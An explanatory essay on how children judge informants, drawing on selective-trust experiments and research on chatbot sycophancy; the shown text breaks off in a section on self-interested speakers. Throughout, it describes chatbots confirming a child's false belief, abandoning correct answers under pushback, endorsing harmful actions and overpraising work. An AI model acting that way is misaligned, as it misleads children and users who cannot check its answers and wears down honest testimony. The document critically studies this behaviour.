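# How children decide whether to trust an AI informant that always agrees

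## What it means to trust an informant, and for an informant to always agree

Selective trust is the tendency to believe some informants more than others based on cues about them. Children show it from about age three or four, and psychologists have studied it since at least the early 2000s, mostly with pairs of human speakers. In this literature, an informant is any person or device that tells a child something the child may believe or reject. Chatbots are a recent kind of informant, and an unusual one because they tend to agree with the user. Suppose a seven-year-old making a poster about the sea tells a chatbot that whales are the biggest fish and asks how long they live. The chatbot agrees that whales are the biggest fish and gives a number of years, which confirms the child's mistaken belief that whales are fish rather than mammals.

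The exchange is invented, but researchers test chatbots in much the same way. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) added a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London") to ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is. The models made more errors when the belief was included. Whether a child would believe such an answer depends on how children judge what others tell them.

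### Testimony and epistemic vigilance

Children have little choice about relying on testimony, which is what an informant tells them rather than what they see for themselves. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, list some of what a pupil has to accept on a regular school day: a muscle the size of a fist pumps the blood, the Moon only appears to change shape, and one of her distant ancestors was a fish. She cannot check any of these claims herself. But speakers can be mistaken or ignorant, and some lie, so a child who believed everything would acquire many false beliefs along with the true ones.

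In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) gave that name to the mental abilities people use to guard against misinformation, whether it comes from error or deceit. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people don't fear collision but still track the paths of others, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when somebody behaves erratically. People can therefore be vigilant and still trust others, as long as they don't trust blindly.

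The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued that people accept a statement first and examine it afterwards, rather than being vigilant from the start. They showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal "true" or "false". When participants were distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. They point to a later experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in which automatic acceptance disappeared for statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father". Researchers still disagree about whether young children accept statements automatically, as the dual-process account below shows.

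Vigilance applies to both the source and the content of a claim. A reliable source must be competent, meaning she has genuine information on the topic, and honest, meaning she intends to share it. Sperber and colleagues call this honesty "benevolence". In experiments with children, the word usually has a wider sense, which is an informant's good will towards the listener as the child perceives it. An informant who says yes in order to please has this good will but lacks the honesty, so she is still a bad source.

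Checks on content compare what the speaker says with what the listener already believes. If the two clash, the listener can dismiss the speaker, correct her own belief, or, if she is confident in both the speaker and the belief, work out which to give up. An informant that repeats the child's own belief produces no clash, and on Sperber and colleagues' account, new information can also raise a listener's confidence in what she already thought. The content check should therefore be nearly useless against an agreeing informant, so the child has to rely on what she knows about the source. This is an inference from the theory, which predates chatbots built on large language models, and nobody measured it in 2010.

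### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on how children judge sources comes from a single design, which *Development of strategic social information seeking* calls the conflicting sources paradigm. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) used it with three- and four-year-olds in *Trust in Testimony*. *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) used the following version.

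1. In the history phase the child watches film clips in which a man puts a familiar object on a table between two women in different-coloured shirts and asks each of them what it is called. Shown a brush, one woman says "That's a brush" and the other says "That's a plate". The experimenter then asks the child for the name, which confirms that the child knows it. There are four such objects.
2. The experimenter asks which of the two women was not very good at answering. This is the explicit judgement question.
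3. The child sees a picture of something she has no name for, such as a toilet flapper, and the experimenter asks which woman she would like to ask about it. This is the ask question. A child who claims to know the name already hears that it is something else.
4. The film resumes, and the women give different made-up names, "toma" and "danu" for instance. The experimenter repeats both and asks the child what the object is called. This is the endorse question.

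The child is asked the ask and endorse questions four times, each time about a new object. Because the names are made up, the child can judge them only by who says them. Pasquini and colleagues also made one woman accurate for half of the children and the other woman accurate for the rest, so that a general liking for pink shirts could not explain the result.

A child who guesses will side with the accurate speaker half the time on average. If one child chooses the accurate speaker in all four trials, that proves little, since one guesser in sixteen would do the same. Researchers therefore test whether a group of children chooses the accurate speaker more than half the time, by a margin that luck would rarely produce. That is all "above chance" means in this literature, so a group can be above chance even when a fair number of its children choose the wrong speaker.

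The procedure varies between studies. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, the speakers state facts about familiar animals, such as where whales live, instead of naming objects. Bernard and colleagues used a rabbit and a cow on video. Their participants answered the ask and endorse questions differently enough that the researchers analysed them separately. This is a reason not to treat the two questions as interchangeable, since a child may be happy to consult an informant and still reject the answer.

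In all these versions, the speakers on the film never hear the child's opinion, so they cannot adjust their answers to match it. A chatbot, however, usually receives the child's opinion, often in the same sentence as the question.

### Judging the speaker, or something simpler

A four-year-old who sides with the woman who knew what a brush was may be reasoning about a trait: the woman knows the names of things, so she probably knows this one too. Or the child may favour whoever got more right, without thinking about why. *Children's Selective Learning from Others* (Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill, 2010) compares this simpler response to that of an adult who ignores the chimes of an inaccurate clock.

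One way to test whether children reason about speakers or only track their errors is to give a speaker an excuse for being wrong. A child who reasons about speakers ought to forgive an error that has a good explanation. Nurmsoo and colleagues report that three- and four-year-olds did not forgive a speaker who had misnamed objects while blindfolded, although they understood that the blindfold was the cause. They responded as if they were judging a clock, by its errors alone. In another game, however, a speaker had to identify a toy hidden in a tunnel, and children were readier to believe her later if she had got its colour wrong after only feeling it than after looking at it. Nurmsoo and colleagues leave the explanation open, but suggest that children may be stricter when learning a word they will go on using, or that keeping track of two speakers at once makes them fall back on a cruder rule.

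Another lean account, from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, is based on attention. The accurate speaker's words match what the child sees, so the child pays more attention to her and learns more from her afterwards. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* (Schütte, Mani and Behne, 2020) tested this by reversing the usual order. Forty-two five-year-olds first heard two unknown speakers disagree about which of two strange objects was a "Mido", and only then saw one speaker name familiar things correctly and the other name them wrongly. Any extra attention the children gave the accurate speaker while she named familiar things could not have affected what they had heard earlier. Even so, of the 37 children who picked a single object, 29 picked the one that the reliable speaker had called a Mido. These 29 children had looked at each speaker for about 28 seconds.

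The children's choices and explanations are good evidence that some five-year-olds reason about traits. When asked to explain their choice, 17 children mentioned how reliable the speakers had been, and 16 of those had chosen the reliable speaker's object. The other 25 split 13 to 12, about what you would expect from guessing.

Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Development of Selective Trust*, propose that children use both fast, automatic processes and slower, effortful reasoning about traits to decide whom to trust. The fast processes supply a default answer, which the slower reasoning sometimes overrides. One default, "general trust", is to believe what people say, much as Gilbert supposed, and it shows most when there is only one informant. The other, "trust the better", applies when there are several, and the child picks whoever has done better overall, whatever the task. The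 slower reasoning requires working memory, self-control and some knowledge of the trait in question, and children tend to use it when the defaults give no clear answer.

The best evidence Hermes and colleagues have for their two-process account comes from two tasks. When one character was strong and the other weak, children chose the strong one even to name unfamiliar objects. When one was strong and the other knowledgeable, so that neither was simply better, they chose the strong character for lifting problems and the knowledgeable one for naming problems. Age alone cannot explain the difference, because the same children did both tasks. The account makes some risky predictions, for instance that adults under time pressure should make the same crude choices as young children, although a sceptic could complain that two processes will fit almost any result. In 2018 Hermes and colleagues still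 listed testing these predictions as future work.

If Hermes and colleagues are right, a child alone with a chatbot is in the situation that least encourages slow reasoning. She has no other informant to compare it with, and if the chatbot agrees with her, she has no conflict to resolve. In experiments with a single unreliable informant, many children kept believing it, and those who stopped were the older ones and those with better self-control. Hermes and colleagues did not study chatbots, so applying their account to them is a guess, but experiments can test it.

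### Four kinds of agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the merits. One suspected cause is training on human ratings, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people prefer. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition, in which a sycophantic model favours responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. This definition covers the whale example but fits less well where there is no plain fact to get wrong, as with a drawing or a quarrel. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) instead use the term "inappropriate agreement", meaning that the model validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when it ought to correct, qualify or resist it. Agreeing with a child who is right is not sycophancy,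 and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that being warm or polite to her is not sycophancy either.

The word "sycophancy" may mislead because it suggests a motive, such as a courtier's desire for approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that models defer to a user's false belief even when no approval is at stake. They see this deference as a by-product of models' useful ability to revise answers based on what they read during a conversation. Here, "sycophancy" refers to a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about motive.

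The pattern takes at least four forms that matter for a child, and the girl with the poster could meet all of them.

The chatbot may confirm a false fact, as it did when she called whales fish.

The AI may drop a correct answer when a child objects. Suppose it had told a child that whales are mammals, she had typed "No, they're not", and it had apologised and agreed. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests for this behaviour. The user makes a false claim, the model corrects it, the user objects with one of ten stock phrases, and the researchers record whether the model gives in.

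An informant that always agrees may also approve of a child's actions. If a girl says she tore up her brother's drawing because he said whales were mammals, a chatbot might tell her that her reaction was fair. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026), which disputes the word "sycophantic" for these systems, describes the adult equivalent. On a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, human commenters often point out the fault, while models tend to offer sympathy and pass over it. Researchers call this social sycophancy, which concerns the user's actions and self-image rather than her factual claims.

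Lastly, the informant may overpraise the child's work, for example by calling her poster brilliant. Unlike agreement, praise rates the child or her work and need not endorse any claim. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that models' excessive praise is mostly for what users produce.

These categories overlap. A model that gives way under pushback comes to agree with the user, and it may end up endorsing either a factual claim or an action. The categories are still worth separating because a model can show one without another. For example, a chatbot that reliably corrects a child about whales may still tell her that every poster she makes is brilliant. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise as distinct behaviours and argues that no single mechanism produces both.

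### How often is "always"?

No chatbot in ordinary use agrees with everything. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) defines π as the probability that a given reply is sycophantic and not impartial. An informant that always agrees has π = 1, and real systems fall below that by an amount that depends on the model and the setting. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that all three models could end up repeating a user's wrong belief, but in different ways and at different rates. The setting can matter more than the model. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), one model agreed with the user 93% of the time when prompted to act as a casual friend. On the same items, it agreed 5% of the time with no persona and 2% as an expert giving an honest assessment. A chatbot that a company sells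 to children as a friend may therefore be closer to π = 1 than the same model with no persona, though that experiment did not involve children.

The more often a chatbot agrees regardless of the truth, the less a child can learn from its agreement. Suppose a chatbot knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, but agrees with the child with probability π whatever the answer is, and otherwise answers honestly. It always says "yes" if her belief is true and says "yes" with probability π if her belief is false, so a "yes" multiplies the odds that she is right by 1/π. If she starts at even odds, a "yes" should raise her confidence to 67% when π is 0.5, but only to 53% when π is 0.9. When π is 1, the chatbot always agrees, and a "yes" should not change her confidence at all.

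That is what she should conclude if she knows π, but a child who takes the chatbot to be impartial will treat every "yes" as proof. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes the same point about reasoners in general: when an informant picks examples to fit the listener's hypothesis, the listener grows more confident with each one but learns nothing about the world. Children have some defence against speakers who give no information. Bernard and colleagues found that by about five they prefer an informant who says "a dibleur is a bird" to one who says "a dibleur is a dibleur". But a chatbot that agrees about the whale seems informative, because it adds how long whales live.

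## Two speakers, one accurate and one not: how children track errors

A child can protect herself against a bad source by remembering who has been wrong before. In 2004, Koenig, Clément and Harris used the two-speaker design to test whether children do this. Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn From Others*, report that the three- and four-year-olds were fairly good at judging which speaker had been accurate. When the speakers disagreed about a new object, the children more often accepted the accurate speaker's name for it.

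*Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with 119 children. When one speaker was always right and the other always wrong, four-year-olds preferred to ask and believe the accurate one, but three-year-olds showed no preference. When the second speaker instead admitted that she didn't know the names, three-year-olds preferred the knowledgeable speaker too. Koenig and Harris suggested that three-year-olds understand ignorance before they understand false belief, so they can make sense of a woman who says she doesn't know what a brush is but are puzzled by one who calls it a plate.

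### Counting errors

Few people outside laboratories are always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues gave their speakers mixed records. They reasoned that a child could trust anyone who has been right at least once, distrust anyone who has been wrong at least once, or keep a rough tally and side with whoever has made fewer errors.

Experiment 1 had 41 children, 21 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds. Each child watched three films. Every film showed a different pair of women, who both named four familiar objects. In one, the more accurate woman was right all four times and the other was always wrong (100% v 0%). In another, the more accurate woman made one mistake and the other was always wrong (75% v 0%). In the third, the more accurate woman was always right and the other was right once (100% v 25%).

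A child who distrusts anyone who has erred cannot choose in the 75% v 0% film, because both women have made mistakes. A child who trusts anyone who has been right cannot choose in the 100% v 25% film. A child who keeps a tally can choose in every film, but Pasquini and colleagues noticed that a four-year-old might also do so with two crude rules, trusting people who are always right and distrusting people who are always wrong. They therefore ran Experiment 2 with 57 children, repeating the 75% v 0% film and adding one in which neither rule applied, because the speakers were right 75% and 25% of the time.

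The table shows how often children chose the more accurate speaker. An asterisk marks a figure that does not differ reliably from the 50% expected from guessing.

| Accuracy of the two speakers | Age 3, ask | Age 3, endorse | Age 4, ask | Age 4, endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% v 0% (Experiment 1) | 70% | 67% | 84% | 88% |
| 100% v 25% (Experiment 1) | 65% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| 75% v 0% (Experiment 1) | 61%* | 50%* | 85% | 80% |
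| 75% v 0% (Experiment 2) | 58%* | 55%* | 72% | 69% |
| 75% v 25% (Experiment 2) | 49%* | 51%* | 53%* | 62% |

Three-year-olds succeeded only when one of the speakers made no errors. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds trust everyone by default and stop trusting a speaker at the first error. Some children, mostly the younger ones, objected to the question of which woman was "not very good" in the 75% v 0% film because they thought it described both. Four-year-olds appear to start from the same default but lower their trust a little with each error, so one mistake does not make them distrust an otherwise reliable speaker.

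The evidence that four-year-olds keep a tally is weaker than the summary suggests. In the strictest test, the 75% v 25% film, they believed the better speaker only 62% of the time and chose whom to ask no better than chance. Pasquini and colleagues think that four-year-olds have trouble when two speakers differ by only one or two errors. After the same film, three-year-olds could tell which speaker was better when the experimenter asked them directly, but they were no more likely to ask or believe her than the other woman. Pasquini and colleagues say they cannot explain this.

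It is also unclear whether four-year-olds count errors or estimate a proportion. Pasquini and colleagues propose a test with three speakers, one who is right in all four of four answers, one who is right in four of eight, and one who is wrong in all four of four. A child who tracks proportions should trust the second speaker more than the third, but a child who counts errors should trust them equally, since both have made four. The difference matters for an informant that a child consults every day. If the child notices ten errors in a thousand answers, a child who tracks proportions will think the informant excellent, while one who counts errors may trust it less than a stranger who has been wrong twice.

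The three-year-olds' success with a perfect speaker also casts doubt on the false-belief explanation. Pasquini and colleagues gave the children in Experiment 1 a standard test, in which a crayon box turns out to hold candles and the child has to say what somebody who hasn't looked inside would expect. Eighteen children got every question wrong, but as a group they still favoured the accurate speaker in both films where she made no mistakes. The films were easier to follow than those used in 2005. The women stayed in the same seats, the experimenter referred to them by the colour of their shirts, and each named four objects instead of three. Part of the earlier failure may therefore have come from trouble keeping track of who was who. But the false-belief test was hard, and even the four-year-olds did no better than chance on it, so Pasquini and colleagues do not rule out a link.

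### A lone speaker and a familiar teacher

A child using a chatbot usually has only one informant, and the evidence on how children treat lone informants is mixed. Sobel and Finiasz recount an experiment by Krogh-Jespersen and Echols in which two-year-olds learned new words equally well from a speaker who had been accurate, one who had been inaccurate and one who had admitted ignorance. Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu found that preschoolers relied on a lone speaker even when she had been wrong, but became selective after seeing two speakers contradict each other. One plausible reason is that it is awkward to reject the only person who is talking to you.

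When Sobel and Finiasz pooled the published experiments, however, the youngest children did better at deciding whose word to accept after watching one speaker than after watching two. They averaged the equivalent of about 67% appropriate choices with one speaker and 61% with two. From age four, the number of speakers hardly mattered. Sobel and Finiasz do not dispute the result of Vanderbilt and colleagues, and they caution that some of these comparisons rest on few studies. A child alone with an informant may still notice its errors, though it is less certain that she acts on them.

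The speakers in these experiments were mostly strangers, whereas a child may talk to the same chatbot for months. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) tested whether a few errors can undo trust in someone the child already knows. The researchers filmed two preschool teachers, one from the child's own school and one from another. Before seeing any errors, three-, four- and five-year-olds all preferred to ask and believe their own teacher. Then half the children saw their own teacher misname four familiar objects while the stranger named them correctly, and the other half saw the reverse.

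The effect of the familiar teacher's errors depended on the children's age. Three-year-olds accepted her word 66% of the time before the errors and 57% afterwards, which was not a reliable change. Four-year-olds' acceptance fell from 68% to 52%, which was not reliable either, although children of this age accepted her word 93% of the time when she had been the accurate speaker. Five-year-olds' acceptance fell from 79% to 15%. Each group had only about ten children, but the five-year-olds' change is too large to be explained by chance.

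The three-year-olds had noticed the errors. Right after the film, they judged the two teachers correctly 67% of the time, but this fell to 27% a few minutes later, after the teachers had named some new objects. By then most of their answers favoured the inaccurate teacher, who had called a spoon a duck. Children of all ages were also somewhat more likely to say that their own teacher had been "just pretending" than to say this of a stranger. Corriveau and Harris infer that younger children notice a familiar person's mistakes and then discount them.

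Corriveau and Harris consider one possible explanation for children's trust in a familiar adult. She makes many claims a child can check, and each one that proves right adds to a "deep reservoir of trust", which later covers claims the child cannot check. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because errors did not change three-year-olds' preference for the familiar adult, and five-year-olds, who have heard far more claims, did not start with a reliably stronger preference. They think a history of friendly contact is the likelier source. But if confirmed claims build even some of the trust, an informant that always agrees would gain it quickly, because every answer it gives would pass the child's check.

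### When a confident speaker is wrong

Chatbots often answer without hesitation, and children are drawn to confident speakers. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers who knew nothing else about two speakers sided with the confident one on 58.8% of trials. When they had first heard the confident speaker get facts about familiar animals wrong, they sided with her on only about 40%.

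Those figures show whom children follow, but not how they interpret confidence. Children might think that a confident person knows more, or they might just like her or find her commanding. In *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues*, Fobert (2024) tried to separate these possibilities. In Study 1, 84 children aged three to eight watched two women name pictures that the children could not see, so they could not tell who was right. One woman raised a finger and said she knew the answer, and the other shrugged and guessed. The experimenter then showed each child twelve cards, said the two women had labelled them, and asked who had written each label. Four labels were right, four were wrong, and four were nonsense words for strange objects.

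Children aged six to eight credited the confident woman with 66% of the correct labels and only 40% of the wrong ones, so they expected confident people to be right. They made no consistent guess about the nonsense words. Children aged three to five credited her with 58% of the correct labels, just short of a reliable preference, and were at chance on the wrong ones. When Fobert asked about the women's abilities more generally, the older children credited the confident woman with knowing more words, but not with knowing more facts, having more skills or being nicer.

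In Study 2, with 87 children of the same ages, the pictures were in view. The confident woman was now wrong four times out of five, and the hesitant woman was right every time. The older children reversed their judgement, attributing 86% of the wrong labels to the confident woman and only 23% of the correct ones. They also thought the hesitant woman knew more words and facts and behaved more kindly. The younger children attributed 61% of the wrong labels to the confident woman, but did not reliably attribute the correct ones to either woman. Fobert's breakdown by year of age suggests that the change comes at about five, but the groups are too small to be sure.

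In both sets of experiments, children gave more weight to a speaker's errors than to a confident manner once they could see the errors for themselves. When they can't see the errors, they have only the speaker's confidence to judge by, at least from about age six.

### How large the effect is, and how dependable

Two reviews have pooled this literature. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, combined 88 experiments from 51 studies of children aged three to six. They found a "medium-to-large" effect in favour of the more knowledgeable informant, and four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to endorse that informant's claims. When the more knowledgeable informant had an unattractive social trait, three-year-olds no longer preferred that informant, but children aged four to six still did.

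Sobel and Finiasz covered 63 papers on word learning, with 6,525 children, mostly between two and five. Where the speakers differed only in accuracy or expertise, children chose the better one 67% of the time on both ask and endorse questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the experimenter asked directly who was better, they identified the better speaker 78% of the time. This tendency is dependable in groups of children, but it is a weak safeguard for any one child.

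The reviews disagree about whether children improve with age on endorse questions. Tong and colleagues found that they do, but Sobel and Finiasz found improvement only on ask questions (an odds ratio of 1.32, where 1 would mean no effect) and direct judgements (1.18). Sobel and Finiasz suggest that the results may differ because they included children under three and treated age as continuous. They also found that children did better on the endorse question if they had just answered an ask question, perhaps because it feels odd to consult one person and then believe the other. Some of the published endorse figures may therefore be slightly too high.

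Not every attempt to repeat the results has worked. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* combines four studies with 374 children aged four to seven. It builds on work by Einav and Robinson, in which both speakers make errors but one speaker's errors are worse. Four-year-olds failed every measure. They identified the better speaker 49% of the time, asked her 51% and believed her 46%, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured there being no effect. Five-year-olds could identify and ask the better speaker, but children believed her more often only from age six, and even at seven they did so just 59% of the time. Judging how bad an error is may well be harder than counting errors, so this does not overturn the simpler result with one perfect speaker. Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings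 and early development of children's selective trust*, still call the preference for reliable sources robust from about four, but consider its presence in younger children debatable.

It is also unclear whether these tasks measure a stable ability. In *Savvy or haphazard?*, 176 children aged three to six did several selective-learning tasks based on different signs of knowledge, and a child's score on one task mostly did not predict her score on another. A child who does well on one such task is therefore not necessarily a discerning listener in general.

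### Scoring an informant that copies the child

In all the experiments with familiar objects, the child already knows the right names. She knows what a brush is, for example, so she can tell which woman misnamed it. Children hold to this knowledge firmly. In Corriveau and Harris's experiments, every child named all four familiar objects correctly, even when the child's own teacher had just misnamed them. But the child is checking answers against her own beliefs, and an informant that agrees with her will match those beliefs whether or not they are true.

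Suppose a child is right about 80% of the yes-or-no questions on some topic. One informant answers independently and is right 90% of the time. Another copies her answers. Over 100 questions, the independent informant will agree with her on 74, including 72 that both get right and 2 that both get wrong. The copier will agree with her on all 100 and be right on 80. If she marks an answer correct whenever it matches her own, she will score the copier at 100% and the independent informant at 74%. She will therefore rank the copier higher, even though it is right 80% of the time and the independent informant is right 90% of the time.

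In general, if the child is right with probability c and an independent informant with probability s, they agree on a yes-or-no question with probability cs + (1 − c)(1 − s). For an infallible informant, s is 1 and the formula reduces to c, so even that informant would score only 80% with this child, lower than the copier. In the example, she would count 26 errors against the independent informant, and 18 of them would be her own.

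The simple rules that Pasquini and colleagues attribute to young children would make matters worse. The independent informant has about a 30% chance (0.74 to the fourth power) of agreeing with the child four times in a row. A three-year-old who rejects a source after its first apparent error would therefore reject the better informant within four questions about 70% of the time, and would never reject the copier. A four-year-old who subtracts a point for each apparent error would take about one point from the independent informant every four questions and none from the copier.

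Partial copying has the same effect, but weaker. A chatbot that copies the child half the time and otherwise answers like the independent informant would agree with her on 87% of the questions and be right on 85%. The more it copied, the more often it would agree with her and the less often it would be right.

None of these experiments included a speaker who copied the child, so this conclusion comes from arithmetic rather than observation. The standard design could not have revealed the problem anyway, because the problem arises only when the child has a wrong opinion for the speaker to copy. The child is right about the familiar objects almost every time, so a speaker who agreed with her would be right too, and she has no opinion about the new objects. There is some reason to think that children would judge a chatbot as they judge people, since *Living in a digital ecology* reports that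 three- and four-year-olds trusted or distrusted voice assistants and robots according to their past accuracy.

The example assumes that the child forms an opinion before she hears the answer and that the copier can tell what it is. If she asks an open question without revealing her guess, the copier has nothing to copy. The example depends little on whether the informants' errors are unrelated to hers. The independent informant could agree with her on as many as 90 of the 100 questions if it tended to miss the same hard questions, and on as few as 70 if it erred only where she was right. In both cases, it would agree with her less often than the copier would.

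The assumption most open to challenge is that the child blames the informant for every disagreement, when she might correct herself instead. In the 75% v 0% film in Pasquini and colleagues' first experiment, both women misnamed one of the objects, and seven children accepted a wrong name for it, generally the one given by the woman who had been right before. The experimenter had offered them only the two wrong names, so this is weak evidence that they had changed their minds. Still, a child may give way more readily on facts about whales that she is unsure of than on the name of a brush she is looking at. The more often she gives way, the less her scoring will count against an accurate informant.

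The copier loses its advantage when the child learns the truth independently of her own opinion, for instance when a teacher corrects her poster. If she then went back over the old answers, she would find 20 errors per hundred from the copier and 10 from the independent informant. Five-year-olds can do something like this. In the experiment by Schütte and colleagues, 74% of them still chose the reliable speaker's object when it appeared on a sheet of paper with neither speaker in sight. But the researchers had excluded children who could not recall who had said what. The children also reasoned from a speaker's record to that speaker's earlier claim, whereas a child trying to catch a copier must reason from a corrected claim back to the informant. Each mistake she finds is also one she made herself, which makes it easy to excuse.

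Even if every answer were checked, the copier would fall behind by only one error in ten questions. The gap would reach two errors after about 20 answers, and the four-year-olds in the 75% v 25% film struggled with a gap of two errors in just four answers. The child could expose the copier sooner by changing her mind. If she tells it on Monday that whales are fish and on Friday that they are mammals, it will agree both times, and she can catch the contradiction if she remembers what it said on Monday.

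## Kind and unkind speakers: how children weigh good intentions

A speaker's record of accuracy shows whether she knows things, but not whether she will share them honestly. Sperber and colleagues consider dishonesty the bigger danger, because speakers' interests rarely match the listener's exactly and speakers sometimes benefit from misleading. Children take some account of a speaker's intentions from about age three, but at first they mostly just favour people who seem kind. They need another two or three years to get good at recognising people who mean to deceive them.

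### Liking a kind speaker and detecting a dishonest one

Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, separated these abilities in three studies of children aged three to five. In the first, even three-year-olds preferred to believe a benevolent informant over a malevolent one. In the second, the researchers described an informant as a liar. Four-year-olds understood that what the liar said was false, but three-year-olds did not. In the third, children heard only that the informant intended to deceive them, and had to work out that it would say something false. They began to do this at around four and kept improving until about age six.

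In *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, Mascaro and Sperber (2019) summarized how children's trust changes with age. Three-year-olds believe an informant even after hearing that it always lies. Four-year-olds no longer do, but they still believe an informant that does not want to help them, which children stop doing by age five.

A child can prefer the kind informant without thinking about truth, since she may just like it better. Detecting a lie takes more reasoning. If a puppet that always lies tells her that a sweet is in the red box, she has to treat the statement as false and conclude that the sweet is in the other box. If she knows only that the puppet wants to trick her, she must also predict that it will lie. Mascaro and Sperber therefore regard these three abilities as distinct parts of epistemic vigilance. The preference for kind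 informants develops first, but it protects a child only as long as kind people tell her the truth.

### Nice or expert

In *When do children trust the expert?* (Landrum, Mills and Johnston, 2013), preschoolers met an eagle expert and a bicycle expert, who gave conflicting answers to questions that only one of them was qualified to answer. Five-year-olds sided with the relevant expert more often than three-year-olds did.

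In a second experiment, the children also learned that one of the men was nice and the other mean. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Kids Trust Nice People Over Smart People*, they believed the nicer man 70% of the time and favoured the relevant expert only if he was also nice. *When do children trust the expert?* found, for example, that children often believed the bicycle expert about eagles if the eagle expert was mean.

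The children may have taken niceness as a sign that the man was honest or knew more, or they may just have liked him better. A digest by the British Psychological Society lists these explanations and reports that Landrum and colleagues found the bias "troubling", because a friendly manner can be deliberate manipulation. A familiar face may be enough to gain a three-year-old's trust. The University of Louisville's *A matter of trust* describes an experiment by Williams and Danovitch with 120 preschoolers, in which three-year-olds believed cartoon characters such as Mickey Mouse over a fruit expert about unfamiliar fruit.

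Children still consider competence when they can see it. In *How do children weigh competence and benevolence when deciding whom to trust?* (Johnston, Mills and Landrum, 2015), 187 three- to five-year-olds chose between a competent but mean speaker and an incompetent but nice one. The Yale Daily News reported that children who had to work out which speaker was accurate could not, but those who were told learned whom to trust. Niceness probably misleads children most when they can't easily tell who knows more.

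### Why young children follow someone who misleads them

Three-year-olds may go on trusting a lone adult who repeatedly misleads them. Mascaro and Morin (2014), in *Gullible's travel*, describe an experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which children looked for a sticker under one of two bowls. Before each guess, an adult pointed to the empty bowl, ten times in a row. The children had heard that she was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they lost, and after each guess they saw where the sticker was. The youngest still did not learn to look under the other bowl.

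One explanation is poor self-control, since children may have to suppress an automatic tendency to accept a statement before they can reject it. In *Can't stop believing*, Jaswal, Pérez-Edgar and colleagues had an adult contradict what 58 children, aged two and a half to three and a half, had just seen. Children with poorer self-control were more likely to accept the adult's version. But Mascaro and Morin point out that Heyman, Sritanyaratana and Vanderbilt found no robust link between self-control and resistance to deceptive advice in five studies.

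Another possibility is that three-year-olds cannot yet think of a statement as false. Mascaro tested this with a similar hiding game, but told the children that what the informant said was "not true". Three-year-olds then rejected the statement and worked out where the object was. But when he asked them afterwards what the informant had said, many replied that the informant had told them the right place, apparently because they were so sure that people tell the truth that they misremembered the lie.

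Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties in hiding, lying, and mistrusting liars*, argue that preschoolers overlook deception because they trust speakers, and that this trust supports verbal communication. A child who hears "look at this gorgeous sobralia" can learn what a sobralia is only if she assumes the speaker is competent and honest. The same assumption would explain why three-year-olds are so bad at hide-and-seek. Mascaro and Morin note that children this age often announce where they are going to hide, or tell the other player where to hide.

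Mascaro and Sperber (2019) tested whether children who learn to avoid a misleading signal have stopped trusting the informant. In their first experiment, a "mean" puppet that did not want the child to find a pompom put a paper marker on the empty one of two boxes. The 25 three- and four-year-olds chose the marked box 62% of the time before they saw any results, but only 16% of the time in the last two of ten rounds. A "nice" puppet that wanted to help then took over. If the children had learned to distrust the mean puppet, they should have gone back to choosing the marked box, but they chose it only 20% of the time. Mascaro and Sperber infer that the children had trusted the mean puppet all along and had decided that the marker meant "empty".

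The children may also have just got into the habit of avoiding the marked box, though a habit would not easily explain their first guesses. Twelve other children, who met only the nice puppet, chose the marked box 62.5% of the time, so hearing that a puppet was mean seemed to make no difference. But neither figure was reliably above 50%, and with such small groups the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

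Young children are very trusting but become warier at around four, and Mascaro and Morin suggest that contact with other children causes the change. Parents and carers mostly want what is good for the child, so she gains little by watching them for tricks. *Epistemology for Beginners* adds that other children are more likely to deceive her in ways that hurt her, and that she can choose among them, so it is worth remembering who is honest. None of the hiding games tests this proposal directly.

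### Speakers with something to gain

Outside experiments, listeners are rarely told that a speaker is mean or a liar. They usually have to guess a speaker's intentions from what the speaker stands to gain, as when a salesman praises his own goods. In *Why should I trust you?*, Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2018) studied whether 47 five-year-olds and 48 seven-year-olds would do this without a hint from an adult.

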